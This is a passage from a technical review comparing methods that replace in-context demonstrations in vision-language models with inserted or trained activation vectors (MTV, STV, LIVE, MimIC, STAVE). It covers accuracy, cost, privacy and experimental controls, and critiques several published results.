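MTV built from 100 prompts scored four to eight points higher than ordinary prompting at every prompt length. But the standard version, which uses 400 demonstrations in prompts of four, scored lower than ordinary prompting with 20 or 25 demonstrations. Anyone with enough memory for 25 demonstrations would therefore need a larger version of MTV to improve accuracy.

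How the demonstrations are grouped also matters. Splitting 800 demonstrations into 200 prompts of four gave 48.3 percent, while 100 prompts of eight gave 50.4 percent. A longer prompt lets the model use more demonstrations together, and averaging over short prompts apparently does not fully replace this.

The fall from 56.4 to 51.4 in the last row is odd, because adding more random prompts should make an average more precise. Huang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that performance reaches a limit on VizWiz, but it may come from an unlucky choice of heads. On the flower task, accuracy stopped improving at 100 examples.

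The choice of demonstrations had a larger effect than their number. When Huang and colleagues replaced random selection with the Facility Location algorithm, which picks examples that represent the whole collection, accuracy rose from 45.6 to 58.1 percent. This gain may not be specific to MTV, because well-chosen demonstrations might also help ordinary prompting. Taking one of the four demonstrations in each prompt from the wrong dataset had less effect. MTV lost 2.2 points on VizWiz and 0.1 on OK-VQA, while ordinary prompting lost 1.0 and 0.5.

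For VILA-1.5, Huang and colleagues made a vector from a single prompt containing four demonstrations, so there was nothing to average.

| VILA-1.5 | VizWiz | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 demonstrations in the prompt | 39.3 | 35.6 |
| MTV from 4 demonstrations | 57.4 | 40.0 |
| MTV from 400 demonstrations | 55.2 | 40.6 |

Four demonstrations worked about as well as 400, so compressing hundreds of demonstrations cannot explain the large advantage over prompting, at least in this model. The search for heads still requires labelled examples (100 in the standard method), and these may account for much of the gain. One could therefore object that selecting heads is itself a form of training.

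Text tasks allow MTV to be compared with a prompt containing just as many demonstrations, because 400 short word pairs fit in a prompt, unlike 400 image-text examples. When translating English words into Spanish, LLaMA-3-8B scored 65.2 percent with 10 demonstrations, 68.5 with 400 and 76.7 with MTV. On antonyms, the scores were 56.0, 57.6 and 61.7. MTV beat the 400-demonstration prompt on both tasks, so it does more than save space. Either the model makes poor use of a long list, or choosing the heads adds something the list lacks.

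### Using the same heads for another task

Finding the heads takes most of the effort, so it would help if one selection worked for several tasks. Huang and colleagues tested this by using the heads selected for VizWiz in VILA-1.5 on OK-VQA. They say the values have to be recomputed for the new dataset, so only the head locations are reused.

VILA-1.5 scored 38.3 percent on OK-VQA with the VizWiz heads, compared with 32.8 without demonstrations, 36.5 with eight in the prompt and 40.6 with heads selected for OK-VQA itself. The VizWiz heads therefore gave 5.5 of the 7.8 points that MTV added. On birds, heads selected for flowers worked slightly better than the birds' own heads, with 89.9 percent compared with 89.7, though prompting alone already reached 88.4.

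The tasks in each pair are similar and have the same answer format. The same heads might work on both tasks because they handle short answers to questions about pictures, or because almost any reasonable selection of heads would work. The second explanation is plausible because Ma and colleagues observed inconsistent searches. Inserting the OK-VQA averages into the same number of randomly chosen heads would show how much the VizWiz selection contributed.

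### Comparison with fine-tuning and earlier task vectors

Unlike fine-tuning, MTV doesn't change the model's weights. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on as many VizWiz examples as MTV used, then tested it on both datasets. They also adapted the function vectors of Todd and colleagues and the visual task vectors of Hojel and colleagues.

| Method | VizWiz | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL without demonstrations | 35.2 | 58.6 |
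| Fine-tuned on VizWiz | 62.0 | 25.1 |
| Function vectors | 36.4 | 59.0 |
| Visual task vectors | 37.0 | 58.9 |
| MTV | 45.6 | 62.0 |

Huang and colleagues call the fine-tuned model VILA-1.5 in their text but list it under Qwen-VL in the table. Fine-tuning lowered the model's OK-VQA score by 33.5 points if it was Qwen-VL, but by only 7.7 if it was VILA-1.5, which started at 32.8. The Qwen-VL label is probably correct. Ma and colleagues also use it when they repeat the figures, but they may have copied both from Huang and colleagues.

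Fine-tuning did much better than MTV on VizWiz. Huang and colleagues emphasize that it did worse on OK-VQA, which they attribute to overfitting and forgetting. However, the OK-VQA comparison favours MTV because the fine-tuned model had trained only on VizWiz, while the MTV score of 62.0 comes from a vector made with OK-VQA examples. A vector made entirely from VizWiz might also do badly on OK-VQA, for example by making the model answer "unanswerable" too often. MTV's advantage is that a user can remove the vector to get the original model back.

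Lighter forms of fine-tuning can also limit forgetting. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Ma and colleagues report that Qwen-VL with LoRA reached 44.3 percent on VizWiz, close to standard MTV, and still scored 57.7 percent on OK-VQA, less than a point below the original model.

The two earlier kinds of task vector barely outperformed Qwen-VL given no demonstrations. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence for choosing values and locations separately, but the methods also differed in other ways. The visual task vectors used only 10 one-shot prompts for the averages and 10 for the search, far fewer than MTV. The function vectors were inserted at layer 20 without a search for a better layer. The separation is also not entirely new. In their original search, Hojel and colleagues averaged activations from prompts with a demonstration but chose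 positions using only the query, as in their final task. The version adapted for Qwen-VL used one-shot prompts for both steps, so it lacked this separation.

### The cost of making and using a vector

MTV requires one-time processing for each task and a small amount of processing for each query. Huang and colleagues measured memory and running time for VILA-1.5 on VizWiz.

| | No demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 | MTV, 400 |
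|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory (GB) | 17.4 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Minutes per 100 runs | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

MTV was faster than prompting with even four demonstrations. It used less memory than 16 demonstrations but more than eight, although Huang and colleagues claim an advantage over both in the caption of their table. The memory figure is the peak while making the vector. According to them, a query afterwards needs only as much time and memory as one without demonstrations. Since 100 queries without demonstrations take 1.1 minutes, MTV's 1.9 minutes probably include some of the one-off work of making the vector.

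The one-off search for heads is slow. Ma and colleagues measured 6,000 seconds for VizWiz in Qwen-VL, compared with 0.49 seconds for each query afterwards. In the table, a query with eight demonstrations takes about 1.2 seconds longer than one with none, so the search would start to save time overall after about 5,000 queries. This estimate is rough because the two measurements used different models and hardware. Ngong and colleagues needed one to two hours to compute the averages and two to five to find the heads, which would raise the threshold to between 9,000 and 21,000 queries.

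A new task that reuses already selected heads needs only the averages from 100 four-shot runs. These runs take 2.7 minutes according to the table, so the vector would save time after about 135 queries. Ngong and colleagues report that the same step takes hours, which is hard to reconcile with 2.7 minutes, although their software may have been much slower.

As with cross-modal patching, storing the processed demonstrations for reuse would reduce the time MTV saves. But stored demonstrations still take up context, whereas MTV leaves it free, so the flower and bird tests could combine MTV with pictures in the prompt.

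### Where the method can be used

MTV requires access to a model's internal activations, so outside users cannot apply it to closed models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. In 2024, these models also learned best from very long prompts. Open models provide the necessary access, and they had more to gain from a substitute for long prompts.

The standard method also needs 500 labelled examples, and the user must know the task in advance. Huang and colleagues suggest using synthetic data or a vector from another dataset when labels are scarce. The VILA-1.5 result suggests that the averages may need very few examples, but the search for heads still needs its own examples. The search uses only the first token of the answer, and the main tasks have answers of a few words at most, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that call for long explanations.

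A vector made from private photographs could also reveal something about them. Ngong and colleagues address this with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. They place each example in only one of the 100 prompts, shrink a layer's activations if their combined length exceeds a limit C, and add random noise to the average. A parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance. With this setting, Qwen-VL scored 50.4 percent on VizWiz, compared with 54.6 percent without the protection. Because the noise is added to the vector only once, later queries do not weaken the guarantee.

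The noise calculation appears to contain an error, however. With 32 layers, each prompt's activations have a total length of at most √32 · C, and Ngong and colleagues conclude that changing one example moves the average by at most √32 · C / 100. But replacing a vector of that maximum length with its opposite moves the average twice as far. If a changed example counts as a replacement, as their proof assumes, the protection is weaker than stated unless they double the noise.

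## Choosing or training the inserted values

MTV inserts the same average into a head for every query, but that average may not be the best value. If some prompts push a head's output towards short names and others towards "unanswerable", the average may work poorly for both. Several later methods also replace demonstrations with stored values, but obtain those values differently. A user with a few hundred labelled examples can choose among values close to those the model produces. Training the values by gradient descent becomes practical with a thousand or more examples.

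### Choosing from 16 candidates per head

Ma and colleagues call their method STV, for sensitivity-aware task vectors. It first looks for the heads that react most to demonstrations. The model processes a query with four demonstrations in front of it, then the same query alone, and the researchers measure how far each head's output moves. Averaged over T queries, the sensitivity of head j in layer ℓ is

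Δ_{ℓj} = (1/T) Σ_t ‖A_{ℓj}(c_t) − A_{ℓj}(q_t)‖

where A_{ℓj} is the head's output, q_t the query alone, c_t the same query with demonstrations, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. STV keeps the 64 heads with the highest scores. The pattern of high scores hardly changed between 100 and 500 samples, but it differed between VizWiz and OK-VQA and between Qwen-VL and Idefics2, so each new task needs its own ranking.

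The score does not show why a head's output changed. Demonstrations lengthen the prompt as well as conveying a task, and large outputs can change a lot without affecting the answer. Hojel and colleagues also ranked positions in MAE-VQGAN by a simple statistic, but patching the top-ranked ones worked badly. Ma and colleagues had more success, possibly because their second step adjusts the inserted values to suit the chosen heads.

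That step starts with each head's outputs on many prompts with demonstrations. The k-means algorithm sorts them into 16 groups of similar vectors, and the centre of each group becomes a candidate for that head. With 64 heads, there are 16^64 (about 10^77) combinations, so STV learns a probability for each candidate with REINFORCE, the method MTV uses to select heads. At the end, STV takes the most probable candidate for each head, whereas MTV draws its final set of heads at random.

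The table gives accuracy in percent. DTD is a dataset of textures, which the models classify in the same two-choice format as the flowers and birds.

| Dataset | Qwen-VL, no vector | Qwen-VL, MTV | Qwen-VL, STV | Idefics2, no vector | Idefics2, MTV | Idefics2, STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 35.2 | 45.6 | 58.3 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 60.6 |
| OK-VQA | 57.8 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
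| DTD | 55.1 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 92.5 |
| Flowers | 55.2 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 86.7 |
| Birds | 56.5 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 90.2 |

STV beat MTV in all ten comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points for Qwen-VL and 3.2 for Idefics2. (Ma and colleagues report averages of 3.2 and 2.4, which do not match their columns.) VizWiz accounts for about half of the total gain in each model. On the other datasets, the lead was between 0.4 and 4.0 points.

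Further tests on VizWiz suggest that the values matter more than the locations. Qwen-VL's accuracy rose from 35.2 to 49.2 percent as Ma and colleagues added sensitive heads, apparently with a single value for each, which put it 3.6 points above MTV. Letting the method choose among several values added another 9.1 points. However, these tests used 300 heads instead of 64. The gains bring accuracy to exactly the published 58.3 percent, so the main result may also come from 300 heads. With more than 300, accuracy fell sharply.

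Better demonstrations reduce STV's advantage. When Ma and colleagues picked representative demonstrations with the Facility Location algorithm, STV rose from 58.3 to 61.9. MTV gained much more from the same change, reaching 58.1. A user who already has MTV working could therefore get most of STV's improvement over MTV on VizWiz by choosing demonstrations more carefully.

STV also cuts the time needed to find the heads from MTV's 6,000 seconds to 88, because measuring sensitivity takes only ordinary runs of the model. But the 88 seconds don't include STV's second step, learning which candidates to insert, whereas MTV's 6,000 seconds include all of its reinforcement learning. Memory use and time per query were the same for both methods.

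### What demonstrations add inside an attention head

The inserted values can also be trained. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) and *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) train vectors to reproduce the effect of demonstrations on the model. Both methods start from the same algebra.

The weight that an attention head gives to token i is proportional to exp(q·k_i), where q is a vector from the token being processed and k_i is a key vector from token i. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors v_i. Let Z_D be the sum of exp(q·k_i) over the demonstration tokens and Z the sum over the query's own tokens. The head's output is

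[ Σ_D exp(q·k_i) v_i + Σ_Q exp(q·k_i) v_i ] / (Z_D + Z)

where the first sum runs over the demonstrations and the second over the query. Dividing the first sum by Z_D alone would give a_D, the output if the head could see only the demonstrations. Dividing the second by Z would give a_Q, the output if it could see only the query. So the full output is

(1 − μ) a_Q + μ a_D = a_Q + μ (a_D − a_Q),  with  μ = Z_D / (Z_D + Z)

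The demonstrations therefore shift the head's output a fraction μ of the way from a_Q to a_D, where μ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. For example, if Z_D is 3 and Z is 1, μ is 0.75. If an entry is 4 in a_Q and 8 in a_D, it is 4 + 0.75 × (8 − 4) = 7 in the output.

The equation is exact for a single head, but a_Q equals the output of a run without demonstrations only in the first layer. In later layers, the demonstrations have changed the query's hidden states, and therefore q, the keys and the values. Both μ and the direction of the shift also depend on q, so they differ from token to token. Replacing the shift with a fixed vector is an approximation, and its accuracy has to be tested experimentally.

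### One trained vector per layer

LIVE adds a vector v_ℓ, multiplied by a trained weight α_ℓ, to the output of each layer ℓ at every token of the query:

h_ℓ′ = h_ℓ + α_ℓ v_ℓ

For IDEFICS-9B, a VLM from 2023 with 32 layers, this makes 131,104 trainable numbers. The model's own weights stay fixed. At each training step, the model processes a query with 32 randomly chosen demonstrations, and then the same query with the vectors and no demonstrations. Training reduces the loss

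L = KL(P_demonstrations ‖ P_vectors) + 0.5 L_answer

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's output probabilities with the vectors differ from those with the demonstrations. The second penalizes a low probability for the correct answer. Because the demonstrations change at every step, the vectors should keep what different sets of demonstrations have in common.

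Peng and colleagues trained LIVE on 8,000 question-answer pairs from VQAv2 and, separately, on 8,000 from OK-VQA. It reached 58.5 percent accuracy on VQAv2 and 50.1 percent on OK-VQA, compared with 56.2 and 48.5 percent for prompts with 32 demonstrations. LIVE took 57 milliseconds per query, while the prompts took 469.

LIVE's vectors outperformed the demonstrations they imitate only when training also used the correct answers. With only the first term of the loss, the imitation term, LIVE scored 54.8 and 46.9, slightly below the demonstrations. Training on the answers alone gave 41.6 and 44.0. Most of the performance therefore comes from imitation.

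The number of training pairs matters a great deal:

| Training pairs | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 29.4 | 49.9 | 53.7 | 56.6 | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| OK-VQA | 30.6 | 41.9 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

With 100 training pairs, LIVE did no better than the model without demonstrations, which scores 29.3 on VQAv2 and 30.5 on OK-VQA. It needed about 2,000 pairs to match 32 demonstrations on VQAv2 and more than 4,000 on OK-VQA. With the 500 examples that MTV requires, LIVE would produce a usable vector, but the result would be worse than with a 32-demonstration prompt.

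Using one vector for all layers lowered accuracy to 37.9 and 41.1 percent, so the layers need different shifts. On VQAv2, extracted vectors fell well short of LIVE. The task vector of Hendel and colleagues reached 43.7 percent at its best layer, and the function vector of Todd and colleagues reached 30.2 percent. Peng and colleagues suggest that extracted vectors capture simple patterns such as answering yes or no. When they decoded the task vector into words, "No" and "Yes" ranked highest, whereas LIVE decoded to words such as "Question" and "Short". However, the task vector answered yes or no to other kinds of question only 111 times, about 1 percent of the 10,000 test questions, which is far too few to explain its 15-point gap with LIVE.

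VQAv2 is also hard to capture in a single vector, because its questions involve counting, recognizing objects, judging colours and many other things. The vector can convey how to answer, but the information about what to look for has to come from the question.

### One trained vector per head

MimIC, the method of Jiang and colleagues, follows the algebra more closely. It trains a separate vector v for every attention head and adds it to the head's output, which is where the shift occurs. It also lets the strength of the shift depend on the token:

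output = a_Q + μ̃ v,  with  μ̃ = exp(f(q)) / (exp(f(q)) + Z)

Here f is a trained linear function of q, and exp(f(q)) replaces Z_D, which the head cannot compute without demonstrations. The direction v is still the same for every query. The vectors and functions together contain about 260,000 numbers, twice as many as in LIVE.

MimIC also differs from LIVE in its training target. It penalizes the squared distance between the hidden states of the query's tokens with and without demonstrations, at every layer, whereas LIVE compares only the final output probabilities. As in LIVE, a second term rewards correct answers. The next table shows results for IDEFICS-9B, with 1,000 training examples for every trained method. The COCO column shows CIDEr scores for captions.

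| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.3 | 30.5 | 63.1 |
| 32 random demonstrations | 56.2 | 48.5 | 105.9 |
| 32 demonstrations with similar images | 58.1 | 51.1 | 110.6 |
| LoRA | 55.6 | 47.1 | 97.8 |
| LIVE | 53.7 | 46.1 | 112.8 |
| MimIC, same strength for every query | 58.0 | 50.9 | 112.5 |
| MimIC, same strength for all heads in a layer | 57.9 | 50.9 | 112.0 |
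| MimIC | 59.6 | 52.1 | 114.9 |

MimIC did best on all three datasets. Jiang and colleagues report that 200 examples were enough for it to outperform prompts with 32 demonstrations. On Idefics2, it scored 69.3, 58.7 and 132.9, compared with 66.2, 57.7 and 122.5 for eight demonstrations in the prompt. These scores come from the best training epoch. If Jiang and colleagues chose that epoch using the test questions, the results are slightly too favourable to the trained methods.

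The two reduced versions help show where the improvement over LIVE comes from. On the question-answering datasets, MimIC with a fixed strength scored 4 to 5 points higher than LIVE, so most of the gain comes from the other changes: separate vectors for each head, their position after attention, and the new training target. Letting the strength vary with the query added only 1 to 2 points. On captions, the fixed-strength version did no better than LIVE, so the variable strength accounts for the whole gain.

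The experiments do not show how much each of the first three changes affects accuracy. Jiang and colleagues did, however, swap MimIC's training target for LIVE's and measure how far the resulting states were from those with 32 demonstrations. On VQAv2, the distance was 43.0 without any vector, 33.8 with LIVE, 32.1 with MimIC trained on LIVE's target and 30.2 with full MimIC. MimIC's target is itself a distance between states, so it was bound to do well by this measure. Even full MimIC removes only about 30 percent of the original distance, yet it answers more accurately than the model does with demonstrations, so close imitation of the internal states is evidently not necessary for good answers.

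Much of MimIC's advantage may be that it needs less data. With 8,000 pairs, LIVE came within about one point of MimIC on VQAv2 and two on OK-VQA. In their own test on COCO captions, Peng and colleagues report that LIVE scored 117.4, higher than MimIC, though LIVE probably had more training data.

In captioning, trained vectors also avoided some of the errors that long prompts cause. With 32 demonstrations in the prompt, 16.8 percent of IDEFICS-9B's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. The figure was 8.5 percent with MimIC and 5.9 percent with no demonstrations. MimIC's captions still mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present than captions written with demonstrations did.

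### Two vectors at the input

Inserting vectors in every layer or head may not be necessary. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (October 2026), Ding, Shi and Zhang add two trained vectors to the input embeddings, before the first layer. They tested the method, called STAVE, on six VLMs and on language models.

One vector goes to the tokens that prompt the answer, namely the last token and any words such as "Answer" just before it. The other goes to most of the remaining tokens, including the question and the image. Each vector w is spread over its N tokens:

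e_t′ = e_t + w / √N

where e_t is the original embedding of token t. The division keeps the total size of the change the same however many tokens there are. Ding and colleagues use two vectors because an image takes up so many tokens. Before training, they measured how strongly the loss in Idefics2 depended on each token. The last token and answer words accounted for 76 percent of this sensitivity, but under 2 percent of a single shared vector would have reached them.

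STAVE learns only from correct answers, not by imitating how the model behaves when given demonstrations. In Idefics2, its two vectors contain 8,192 numbers in total, one sixteenth as many as LIVE uses. The table shows averages over three runs, again with 1,000 training examples.

| Method | LLaVA-Interleave, VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO | Idefics2, VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 demonstrations | 68.6 | 48.4 | 118.9 | 67.4 | 57.4 | 119.3 |
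| LoRA | 74.7 | 53.1 | 129.4 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 132.8 |
| LIVE | 75.2 | 53.7 | 129.8 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 128.2 |
| MimIC | 75.2 | 55.7 | 128.1 | 71.3 | 59.7 | 132.4 |
| STAVE | 76.1 | 55.8 | 130.5 | 73.4 | 61.0 | 134.2 |

A second laboratory reproduced the main finding about the earlier methods, with LIVE and MimIC both beating eight demonstrations on every dataset. The ranking of the trained methods is less certain. MimIC was better than LIVE on Idefics2, but on LLaVA-Interleave the two tied on VQAv2 and LIVE did better on captions. LoRA, which had looked weak in the earlier studies, came close to MimIC. STAVE has a clear lead on VQAv2, but on LLaVA-Interleave it beats MimIC on OK-VQA by only 0.07 points.

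A vector trained for one prompt format can fail completely in another. STAVE trains on prompts both with and without demonstrations, whereas MimIC's vectors are active only in prompts without them. When Ding and colleagues added one demonstration to LLaVA-Interleave's captioning prompt, MimIC's score fell from 128 to below 5.

Ding and colleagues also inserted the two vectors separately. In Idefics2, the correct answer's first token often ranked first among the task's possible answers even without a vector, but the model produced something else. Inserting only the vector on the answer tokens was enough to make it answer, while the other vector improved the ranking but rarely changed the output by itself. So training works partly by getting the model to output, in the expected form, answers it could already compute.

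Like the trained vectors for spatial relations, these may not resemble anything the model forms from demonstrations, which limits what can be learned from them about in-context learning. LIVE and MimIC are closer to in-context learning because they imitate it, but both also train on the answers. STAVE, which does not use demonstrations as a target, is closer to a very small form of fine-tuning.

### Adding noise to protect private examples

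One advantage of plain averages over trained vectors is that the influence of any one example is easy to limit. Ngong and colleagues use this in the private version of MTV described earlier. A private demonstration in a prompt is exposed every time the model answers, so the same protection takes more noise as the number of answers or tokens grows, whereas an average needs noise only once. With m prompts and the length limit C, one prompt contributes at most C/m to a layer's average, so more prompts allow the same protection with less noise.

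The guarantee concerns any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results of the procedure M:

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

The small allowance δ is 0.00001 here. Ngong and colleagues tested five values of ε:

| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Reported effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | no exact figure |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | above this level, classification matches or beats ordinary MTV |
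| 1 | 2.7 times | VizWiz falls from 54.6 to 50.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | no exact figure |
| 5 | 148 times | VizWiz comes close to ordinary MTV |

These results are for Qwen-VL, and the loss of 4.2 points at ε = 1 is uncertain. In tests of other settings, Ngong and colleagues report two more results for what seems to be the same configuration, 49.1 and 52.0 percent. The first has a standard deviation of 10.3 points, more than twice the loss.

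The choice of heads can also reveal private data. When similar public examples exist, the search can use those without revealing private data. For VizWiz, Ngong and colleagues used questions from VQAv2. Without public data, they learned the selection probabilities from the private examples, drew 2,000 sets of heads, kept the 12 most frequent, and added noise when choosing among these. But they added no noise to the learning step, so the private examples influence which 12 sets are available. The proof covers only the final choice, so the privacy guarantee for this version is incomplete.

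A more basic puzzle is that the noise is much larger than the average it is meant to hide. With 100 prompts, 32 layers and C = 1, the published formulas give noise with a standard deviation of about 0.21 for each number at ε = 1. A layer has 4,096 numbers, so its noise has a length of about 0.21 × √4096, or 13, while the average has a length of at most 1. Even at ε = 5, the noise is about three times as long as the average. Correcting the error in the noise calculation mentioned earlier would double the noise.

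If the software follows the formulas, the model receives almost pure noise, yet its accuracy on VizWiz is still 15 points higher than without a vector. Perhaps the search finds heads whose normal output lowers accuracy, so that replacing it with nearly anything helps. A simple control would be to insert noise alone. If that worked as well, the private examples would contribute little through the inserted values, and there would be no need to use them for the average.

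### Data, time and accuracy compared

OK-VQA on Idefics2 is the closest thing to a common test, although the private method has no exact published score on it. The last two columns show percent accuracy without demonstrations in the prompt.

| Method | Labelled examples | What the method learns | One-off time | No vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTV | 500 | which heads to overwrite | 6,000 s | 52.4 | 53.0 |
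| STV | at least 400 | which candidate to insert | 88 s, plus learning the values | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| Private MTV | 900, plus some for the heads | which heads to overwrite | 3 to 7 hours | – | – |
| LIVE | 8,000 | a vector and weight per layer | not given | 43.1 | 58.5 |
| MimIC | 1,000 | a vector and strength per head | not given | 43.1 | 58.7 |
| STAVE | 1,000 | two input vectors | not given | 29.5 | 61.0 |

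The times come from different hardware, and those for MTV and STV were measured with Qwen-VL on VizWiz. LIVE goes through 8,000 training pairs ten times, and each step needs a run with 32 demonstrations. At 0.47 seconds per run on IDEFICS-9B, a rough estimate is that those runs alone would take about ten hours.

The accuracies are not directly comparable either. LIVE and MimIC used the base version of Idefics2, and the scores without a vector range from 29.5 to 52.4, which suggests that prompts or scoring also differed. Subtracting one column from the other would make STAVE look about 50 times as effective as MTV, mainly because STAVE's score without a vector was so low.

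Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Ding and colleagues compared their method, STAVE, with MTV and STV on five datasets, using Idefics2 and Qwen-VL. STAVE had a higher average score than either. STV and STAVE both store 8,192 numbers (in STV, 128 for each of 64 heads), so training the values worked better than choosing them from the model's activations when the amount of stored information was the same. This agrees with STV's gain over MTV, most of which also seems to come from better values.

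Extraction still needs less memory than training. MTV and STV only run the model forwards, so they work on hardware that can barely hold the model, and STV needed less than 20 gigabytes. Training even a tiny vector requires backpropagation through the whole frozen model, which takes more memory as the model gets larger.

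## Checking that an inserted vector carries the task

An inserted vector can raise a model's accuracy without specifying a task. It might only make the model give short answers, or switch off attention heads that were interfering. The gain can also look large because the comparison prompt was poor. Controls can test each of these explanations, and the published studies ran some of them.

### Six controls

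Suppose researchers insert a vector for naming capitals, and the model then names the right capital for 40 percent of flags. Six comparisons would help explain that score.

| Control | What to run | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Query alone | The flag, with no vector and no demonstrations | The model names capitals anyway |
| Majority answer | Always give the most common answer in the demonstrations | The vector only favours frequent answers |
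| Random heads | The same averages in equally many random heads | Changing any heads would help as much |
| Wrong task | The vector for currencies | Any vector from a similar prompt would work |
| Shuffled labels | A vector from flags paired with the wrong capitals | The vector conveys only the format and the kind of answer |
| Well-tuned prompt | The best prompt that the same labelled examples can produce | The vector only beats a poor prompt |

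The next table shows which of these controls three of the main studies ran.

| Control | Luo and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Hojel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | yes | for question answering | only in Llama 2 |
| Majority answer | yes | no | no |
| Random heads or positions | no | no | yes |
| Wrong task | in part | in part | in part |
| Shuffled labels | no | no | no |
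| Few-shot prompt | 5 demonstrations | 4 to 25 demonstrations | 1 demonstration |

A score for the query alone is hard to interpret without the score for guessing. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, the later version of their study of spatial relations, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) report that OpenFlamingo scored 4.8 percent on generated pictures with the query alone, while naming another object at random would score 20 percent. A vector that only made OpenFlamingo name some other object could therefore add about 15 points without conveying any relation. Qwen3-VL already scored 19.5 percent with the query alone, so it had less to gain this way.

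A comparison with random positions needs several draws, because a single draw could make a method look much better or much worse than chance. When Hojel and colleagues patched random positions in MAE-VQGAN, the inpainting error ranged from 1.2 to 3.8 across the four data splits. On one split, the random positions had a lower error (1.2) than the positions selected by causal mediation analysis (1.8).

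All three studies offer partial evidence about what happens when the inserted vector is for the wrong task. Luo and colleagues inserted a vector for one task while the prompt asked for another, and showed that a vector can bring in its own task. Huang and colleagues took one demonstration in four from another dataset, but replacing all four would be a proper test. In MAE-VQGAN, the version with shared positions uses the same positions for every task, so only the inserted values change. But the query images change too, and a grey photograph or one with a hole in it already hints at the task. Segmentation and the identity task allow a better test because both start from ordinary photographs. In language models, Hendel and colleagues came closest to the full control when they inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with demonstrations of another.

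One test is to build a second vector from demonstrations with shuffled labels and compare its effect with the original's. Todd and colleagues shuffled labels, and Fu and colleagues mixed relations, for a different purpose, which was to find the important heads. If the shuffled vector works just as well, the original may convey only the kind of answer. A model shown flags with the wrong capitals can still infer that the answer should be a capital, and it may already know which one. The test is more informative for a task whose answers do not give away the rule, such as naming the object above another.

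The few-shot prompts in these studies were not well tuned. On VizWiz, Huang and colleagues used the instruction "answer the question in the same way as the examples" for every method. When the prompt had no demonstrations, this instruction referred to examples that did not exist, which may have lowered the query-only score. They also tried representative demonstrations for MTV, but published no score for a prompt containing demonstrations chosen the same way.

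Trying many random sets of demonstrations would probably not raise prompting to MTV's score. With eight demonstrations, prompting averaged 42.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over five random seeds, while MTV built from prompts of the same length scored 50.4 percent. If prompting scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 32 random sets would score about three points above the average. Better selection of demonstrations, a better instruction and a different template remain untested.

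### Whether choosing heads is a form of training

MTV's search adjusts one number for each attention head until the model does well on labelled examples. This is a small amount of training, so a gain in accuracy may come partly from the search and not only from what the model formed from the demonstrations. Results on VILA-1.5 give this objection some support, because a vector from four demonstrations worked about as well as one from 400.

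The objection matters more for methods that select from more options, because the number of options limits how much information from the labelled examples the selection can store. A choice between two options, for example, can store at most one bit.

| Method | What the labelled examples select | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal patching | one of 32 layers | 5 bits |
| STV | one of 16 values for each of 64 heads | 256 bits |
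| MTV | on or off for each of 1,024 heads | 1,024 bits |
| Search in MAE-VQGAN | on or off for each of 1,152 groups | 1,152 bits |

The MTV figure assumes 32 layers with 32 heads each. A search with 100 examples will use much less than the limit, but the differences are large. Five bits cannot store a list of capitals, and Luo and colleagues used the same layer for all six tasks. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain their cross-modal results.

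Defenders of MTV can reply that the model's weights stay frozen and that the inserted values come from ordinary prompts. The search chooses only where to insert those values. The heads selected for VizWiz also gave most of the usual gain on OK-VQA, which suggests that the search did not simply memorize its examples.

This reply doesn't address whether the search helps mainly by switching off heads whose normal output lowers accuracy, a possibility raised by the noise in the private version of MTV.

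To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the whole search with different values:

- averages from correct demonstrations
- averages from demonstrations with shuffled labels
- averages from another task with the same format
- averages from queries without demonstrations
- noise of the same length as the real averages

Each version needs its own search, because heads selected for the correct averages would put the other values at a disadvantage. Let A_0 be the accuracy without a vector, and let A_correct and A_shuffled be the accuracies after separate searches. The total gain then splits into two parts:

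A_correct − A_0 = (A_correct − A_shuffled) + (A_shuffled − A_0)

Part of the gain comes from pairing inputs with their correct answers, and the rest comes from the search, the format and the set of possible answers. For Qwen-VL on VizWiz, A_0 is 35.2 and A_correct is 45.6, a gain of 10.4 points. If the shuffled version reached 44, correct pairing would account for only 1.6 of those points, but if it stayed near 35, correct pairing would account for nearly all of them. The versions with noise and with plain queries would then show how much of the rest comes from switching heads off.

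The final test must also exclude the examples used for selection. Hojel and colleagues checked their search every 50 steps and kept whichever of the 12 versions did best on a "held-out test set". They write that their search methods used only training images, so this set was probably separate from the final test, but the wording leaves some doubt.

### What the scores measure

The first-token rule that Luo and colleagues used is easy to apply and requires no judgement, but a vector could raise the score without carrying the task. Without context, Idefics2 rarely named a capital, although its score with image demonstrations shows that it knew many. A vector that only stopped it from captioning the flag could therefore raise the score considerably.

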